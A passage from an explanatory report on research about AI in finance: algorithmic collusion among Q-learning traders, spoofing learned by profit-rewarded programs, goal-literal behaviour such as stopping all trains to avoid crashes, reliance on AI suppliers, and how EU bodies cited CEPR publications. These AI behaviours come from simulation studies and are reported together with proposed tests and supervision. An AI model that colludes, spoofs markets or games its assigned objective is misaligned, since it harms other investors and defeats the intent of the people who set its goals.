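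A learning program can reach the same result without doing this calculation. In Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error, the program keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. It begins by trying actions at random. After each action, it adjusts that action's estimate towards the profit it just made plus *d* times the highest estimated value in the next situation. Over time it experiments less and more often picks the action with the highest estimate.

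With *d* at 0.6, undercutting looks good at first because it earns 8. If the rival has learned to respond with a narrow spread, low profits follow and the estimate for undercutting settles near 11. The estimate for keeping the spread wide settles near 12.5, so the program keeps it wide, though nobody has told it to collude or to punish a rival. It could also settle on wide spreads by accident, if it tried narrow spreads only when its rival's were narrow too, earned 2, and stopped experimenting too soon.

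Calvano and co-authors found the first pattern in simulated product markets. Their Q-learning programs settled on high prices, and when one cut its price, the others cut theirs, as in a price war.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji extended this idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, which Dou presented at the IESE workshop. Their programs act as informed traders rather than market makers. Each receives a private signal about what an asset will pay and decides how much to buy or sell. Buying pushes the price up and leaves less profit on each share. Because competitors bear part of that cost, each trader buys more than is best for the group. If they all place smaller orders, they all earn more, as with wide spreads in the example above.

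In some settings, the programs learned, without communicating, to hold back. Other investors lost more to them, and prices contained less information, because informed traders' knowledge reaches prices through their orders. Trading also became harder for everyone else.

This shows that such collusion is possible, not that it is happening. According to the report's introduction, some studies suggest that AI-driven trading firms already behave this way. But Foucault's chapter cites only simulations for financial markets and calls for more research. The closest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Those that adopted pricing algorithms raised their margins by 9% where they had competitors, and by 28% where there were only two stations.

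Some conditions for collusion do exist in share trading. Six algorithmic firms account for more than 70% of trading on Euronext, the pan-European exchange. Dutch trading firms told their regulator that 80% to 100% of their algorithms use machine learning. But it is unclear how many of these algorithms learn their own strategies, like those in the experiments, and how many only supply forecasts to fixed trading rules.

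Regulators would also struggle to recognise collusion from prices alone. In an experiment by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, Q-learning market makers charged more than the competitive price but, contrary to standard theory, came closer to it when their customers were better informed. A market with wide spreads may therefore be more competitive than one with narrow spreads if its market makers face greater risks.

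### Corporate finance and governance

Economists have long studied managers who pursue their own interests instead of their shareholders'. Jiang's chapter argues that AI creates a different problem, because it follows its assigned goal too literally. When Oxford researchers asked a program to design a rail network without crashes, it stopped all the trains. A program told to improve a company's cash flow might pay every supplier as late as the law allows.

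The chapter's most relevant evidence is on spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders see false demand. Byrd (2022) and Balch and co-authors (2025) rewarded trading programs for profit in a simulated market. By experimenting, the programs learned that placing orders and quickly cancelling them moved prices in their favour. American law forbids this only if the trader intended to cancel, and a program leaves no emails that reveal an intention. Jiang does not estimate how often this happens in real markets, so this is again evidence of what programs can learn to do.

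AI also changes who benefits from public information. American rules require companies to disclose important news to all investors at once, but a fund with better software can process a long filing and trade on it before others have read it. The chapter therefore recommends publishing accounts in formats that cheap software can also read.

Automatic contracts carry another risk. Some bank bonds turn into shares when the bank gets into trouble. If a program converts them as soon as the share price falls below a set level, investors may sell in anticipation, which lowers the price and triggers more conversions. A person could stop the conversions, but investors might then doubt that the contract would ever apply. Jiang proposes writing exceptions into contracts in advance, for example by reopening loan terms when house prices fall sharply.

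### Dependence on AI suppliers and financial stability

Nvidia sells over 90% of the specialised chips used for AI in data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud computing market. In a survey by the Institute of International Finance, 89% of financial institutions already used generative AI and 94% expected to use more AI from outside suppliers. A fault or cyberattack at one supplier could therefore disrupt many banks at once.

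The ranking of AI model makers has changed faster than that of the companies supplying computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 69% of generative AI revenue in 2023, but by late 2026 Anthropic and Google also had models among the strongest, and Chinese developers offered the best models that were free to download. This supports the report's view that the ranking could change quickly. The dependence on large technology companies remains, however, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and a bank that switches models may still rely on the same cloud provider.

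The report also warns that programs with similar data and methods could all sell at once and turn a fall in prices into a crash. The executive summary says that trading strategies often converge when they learn from overlapping data. But Foucault's chapter finds no evidence so far that AI has made investment funds' trading signals more alike, and adds that more varied data could make them less alike.

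The historical examples don't settle the matter. In 2010 an algorithm sold American share futures too fast for the market and set off the "Flash Crash". In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in a day because its algorithms malfunctioned. Both cases show how quickly automated trading can do damage, but they were caused by bad design rather than by learning programs that had come to behave alike. There is a stronger case for worrying about shared suppliers, because financial firms already depend on them and the ways this dependence could fail are familiar.

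### The recommendations

IESE Insight's *How artificial intelligence is transforming finance* condenses the report's advice into nine recommendations, including safety tests for trading algorithms and more technical expertise inside regulators. Many of the recommendations are broad, and the authors admit that their goals can conflict. For example, sharing customers' data can help new lenders compete but reduces privacy.

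On competition, the report suggests stronger antitrust oversight and more disclosure of how trading algorithms work. It also discusses having exchanges collect orders for a short time and then execute them together. This would discourage the race for speed, because being a fraction of a second faster would no longer bring a profit. But it wouldn't necessarily prevent collusion, because programs could also learn to compete less aggressively over a series of auctions.

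The legal proposal is to judge firms more by the harm their programs cause and less by what anyone intended. This would close the gap in the law on spoofing and give firms a reason to test their programs. The proposal is harder to apply to collusion, because a court would need to know what the competitive spread would have been, and the experiment by Colliard and co-authors shows how misleading spreads can be.

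Testing is more promising. The report suggests that bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute could examine trading algorithms, and how they interact, before firms use them. A tester could run several together, force one to undercut, and see whether the others punish it. These tests would have to be repeated, since a program that keeps learning may behave differently after a month of trading. EU rules already require firms to test their algorithms and have a switch to turn them off. The report proposes adding stress tests, records of how each program was designed and rewarded, and human supervision. A person can't check every trade in a market that moves in milliseconds, so supervision mostly means setting limits and stopping programs that break them.

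The report's advice on suppliers is less developed than its diagnosis of the problem. It suggests exploring ways to measure which AI systems matter most to financial stability, modelled on the rules for the world's largest banks, but doesn't specify which companies should qualify or what extra duties they would have. Supervisors could start by asking how long each bank could keep operating if its main cloud or AI supplier failed, a simpler question that needs no new theory of AI.

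## How European policymakers have received and cited these publications

There is little public evidence that European policymakers have used CEPR Press's titles on AI. The only clear citation of a CEPR edition at an EU body comes from one of that edition's authors. An IMF paper discusses the essay on pro-worker AI, but cites a version from MIT. An EU advisory committee has used the phrase "pro-worker AI" and European trade unions have credited Acemoglu, but there is no clear sign that either relied on a CEPR text.

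The evidence is thin, partly because the search was brief. One search each for citations by the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the OECD found no confirmed case. No search covered the European Parliament, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), national central banks, the think tanks Bruegel and CEPS, or Google Scholar, and none looked for uses of the 2025 lectures. Further searches could find citations that would change this assessment.

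### Citations of the essay and the finance report

The fullest discussion of the essay by staff of an international body is in *The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI* by Comunale and Manera (2024), an IMF working paper from March 2024. In a passage on policies for displaced workers, they report the proposal to tax labour and machines equally but don't recommend it. They then describe a different study, in which the best results come from a tax on robots, or from a higher tax on capital income combined with a lower one on unskilled wages. The paper carries the usual notice that the views in it are not the IMF's.

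Manera co-wrote the research on American taxes behind the proposal, so the citation does not show that the essay persuaded an outsider. The footnote links to MIT's version, which Acemoglu and colleagues revised on 19 September 2023, shortly before CEPR published its own.

Other readers also encountered the essay as an MIT paper. The World Bank featured it in a blog post dated 12 December 2023, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What we're reading about productivity growth and jobs* (2023). Acemoglu also cited the MIT version in a written statement to the US Senate. None of these documents contains the label "Policy Insight 123".

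Gambacorta, one of the finance report's four authors, cited it under CEPR's name in slides for a 2025 event at the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. The slides cite the report for a comparison of generative AI with older statistical methods and link to the VoxEU column about it. They show that the report reached an audience concerned with financial stability, but not that anyone there used it afterwards.

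### "Pro-worker AI" in Brussels

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. On 22 January 2025 its members debated an opinion with a familiar title, *Pro-worker AI*, according to the record of proceedings (EESC, 2025). The committee's summary, also titled *Pro-worker AI*, calls for an EU legal instrument to enforce consultation with workers when employers introduce AI, and for public training programmes so that AI enhances people's work instead of replacing them. The employers' group proposed a counter-opinion, which lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions.

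This resembles Policy Insight 123, which also calls for workers to have more influence over AI. But the summary names neither the essay nor its authors, and European trade unions were demanding a say over new technology long before 2023. A better sign of influence would be a proposal that is central to the essay and unusual in Brussels, such as equal taxes on labour and software, but the summary doesn't mention tax.

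*Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, a policy paper from March 2026, cites the EESC's opinion for the phrase, so people in Brussels can now pick it up without reading the economists. The paper then discusses a report that the European Parliament adopted in late 2025 on AI and algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and assess work.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* credits Acemoglu, one of the essay's authors, with the argument that AI's effects depend on political choices, including laws, public investment, competition rules and taxes. It endorses the general argument and mentions his Nobel prize, but does not cite a particular publication. Acemoglu had been making this case for years. In *The governance of artificial intelligence*, a working paper from a Rome university, Goos and Savona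 (2023) trace a similar argument to work he published in 2021, including the warnings that companies may use AI to automate work instead of helping workers, and to monitor staff excessively.

The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, published a paper on the essay's subject on 12 March 2024, five months after CEPR published the essay. In *AI and the future of work*, Grossi, Técourt and Torchio (2024) ask whether generative AI will replace workers or make them more capable. They expect it mostly to help workers, but also to push more people into insecure work for online platforms. None of the paper's 50 endnotes cites a CEPR Press title, though one cites a 2015 journal article by Autor to support the point that earlier automation mainly took over routine tasks. The absence of CEPR Press titles is more informative here than in most papers because these authors were looking for research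 on exactly this question.

One likely reason for the lack of citations is that EU law on AI has mostly dealt with other subjects. Grossi and colleagues complain that the AI Act neglects the labour market. Comunale and Manera found more generally that regulators concentrated on subjects academic economists had hardly studied. The essay was also poorly suited to EU policymaking because it focused on the United States, and taxes on wages in Europe are mainly a matter for national governments.

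### A worked example: the G7 expert panel

In 2024 the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up a panel of eight experts on AI, which published *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking* (Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) that December. The document could support a strong case for CEPR's influence. Korinek, who leads CEPR's AI network, sat on the panel. Its references include work by Acemoglu, Autor, Johnson, Gambacorta and Gensler, who all contributed to CEPR Press publications on AI. The panel also warns about algorithmic collusion and about banks relying on similar AI systems, two of the main concerns in CEPR's finance report.

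All of this is true, but it doesn't show that the panel used anything from CEPR Press. The result depends on which of the 113 references one counts.

| What to count | Number of references |
|---|---|
| CEPR Press titles | 0 |
| Articles in *Economic Policy*, the journal in which CEPR has a stake | 2 |
| Works by authors of CEPR Press's texts on AI | 9 |
| Those nine plus Korinek's other works | 14 |

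Counting references by author instead of by publication would therefore credit CEPR with about one in eight. The nine works include Acemoglu's sceptical forecast, a book by Acemoglu and Johnson, and a BIS working paper on AI in finance by Gambacorta, Korinek and three others. Other publishers issued all of them except the forecast, which appeared in *Economic Policy*.

CEPR Press published the finance report in 2025, too late for the panel to have taken its warnings from it. The panel could have cited Policy Insight 123, which had been available for 14 months, but did not. It also did not adopt the essay's position. The panel treats whether AI will complement or replace workers as an open question, and its ten recommendations include monitoring the labour market but not taxing labour and machines equally.

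Korinek probably influenced the panel's advice. The panel advises governments to prepare for three scenarios, including one in which AI reaches human-level abilities within three to five years, and it cites an article on this kind of planning that Korinek wrote for an IMF magazine in 2023. But the panel lists Korinek under the University of Virginia and Brookings, and seven other people helped write the text. This is evidence about Korinek's work as an adviser, for which CEPR deserves at most indirect credit.

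### Advisory and public roles

Johnson has the most prominent government role of the essay's three authors. The British government made him an AI Ambassador, as MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* (2025) reported on 20 November 2025. He then became chair of the UK's new AI Economics Institute on 8 June 2026, according to MIT Sloan's *Simon Johnson*. The institute is part of the government and will study AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth. It takes over an existing official unit on the future of work.

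Johnson's role as ambassador could matter more for British policy than citations of the Policy Insight, because he can now make his case to ministers directly, but it doesn't show that the government has used the publication. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* presents him as a Nobel laureate, a former chief economist of the IMF and co-director of an MIT research centre. His brief is to speed up the adoption of AI while spreading the benefits widely, whereas the Policy Insight's main concern is that companies are adopting the wrong kind of AI. Better evidence of its influence would be a recommendation from the institute to fund AI that complements workers, or to change how Britain taxes labour and software.

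Vives advised policymakers on AI before the finance report existed. On 21 March 2024 he spoke at a G7 seminar in Florence, and his slides, *AI in finance* (Vives, 2024), cover lending, algorithmic trading and risks to the financial system, all of which the finance report later covered. The G7's expert panel was working on the same subjects that year, but its references include none of Vives's research. The talk may have influenced officials who heard it, but the published documents don't show whether it did.

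Escrivá, the governor of the Bank of Spain, contributed to a CEPR publication himself. His opening chapter shows that he thought the project worth his time, but it does not commit the bank to the report's recommendations, which other people wrote.

### Events and press coverage

People from at least three national central banks took part in the IESE conference on the report by Foucault and colleagues, held on 21 March 2025, and the workshop before it. They included Escrivá, the discussant from the Bank of Portugal, and an economist from the Bank of Italy who presented related research. IESE Business School later published an article saying that AI could undermine trust in finance if policymakers failed to respond. IESE runs the series, so the article is publicity rather than independent press coverage.

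The ideas in Policy Insight 123 have attracted more journalists. *How to make AI "pro worker"* (Axios, 22 April 2024) reported on a talk in which Acemoglu described generative AI as a flexible tool for people to use in their work. Axios introduced him as an MIT professor.

Press coverage from 2026 is easy to attribute to the wrong essay, because Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson used the key phrase "pro-worker AI" in both their 2023 essay and a new one that CEPR did not publish. They launched the new essay at an online event on 25 February 2026, described in The Hamilton Project's *AI + work* (2026). John Cassidy discussed it in *The New Yorker* on 2 March, according to MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?* (2026).

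### Why citation counts are unreliable

The available citation counts for the finance report are close to zero. EconPapers had no citations for Escrivá's *The transformational impact of artificial intelligence for the financial sector* (2025) on 10 June 2026. On 10 May, a page for the whole report by Foucault and colleagues on IDEAS, another index that uses RePEc's data, had no list of works citing it. IDEAS does list works that cite Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, but this contrast exaggerates the difference in how much people have used the two texts.

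Citations of these publications are hard to count, partly because a free policy essay usually exists in several versions. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's essay is an MIT memo, a CEPR Policy Insight and a VoxEU column. The finance report is a CEPR book with a separate index entry for each chapter, a paper in an HEC Paris research series, a file on the paper-sharing site SSRN and another VoxEU column. A count for any one version misses citations of the others. Duplicates can also inflate a count. For example, the list of works citing Acemoglu's forecast includes two versions of a 2025 paper by Simone Vannuccini.

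Index records can also be missing or wrong. RePEc's list of complete CEPR eBooks stops at 2020, although its separate catalogue of chapters has much newer entries. The database Policy Commons dates the 2023 essay by Acemoglu and colleagues to 4 May 2024 and gives it a summary about the cost of cutting trade with China, so someone searching there for research on AI and jobs could easily miss it.

The largest gap is probably use without citation. RePEc counts citations in the reference lists of economics papers, but officials often write speeches, briefings and internal notes that have no reference list. A finance ministry economist could put an idea from a Policy Insight in a memo to the minister and leave no public trace. A citation index would also miss the ETUC's public reference to Acemoglu, which it could not match to any one publication.

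Even an accurate count of citations would not measure agreement, because it would give the IMF paper's neutral summary of the tax proposal the same weight as a government's decision to adopt it. Interviews with the officials who drafted a policy, or earlier drafts of the policy, would be much better evidence of where an idea came from.
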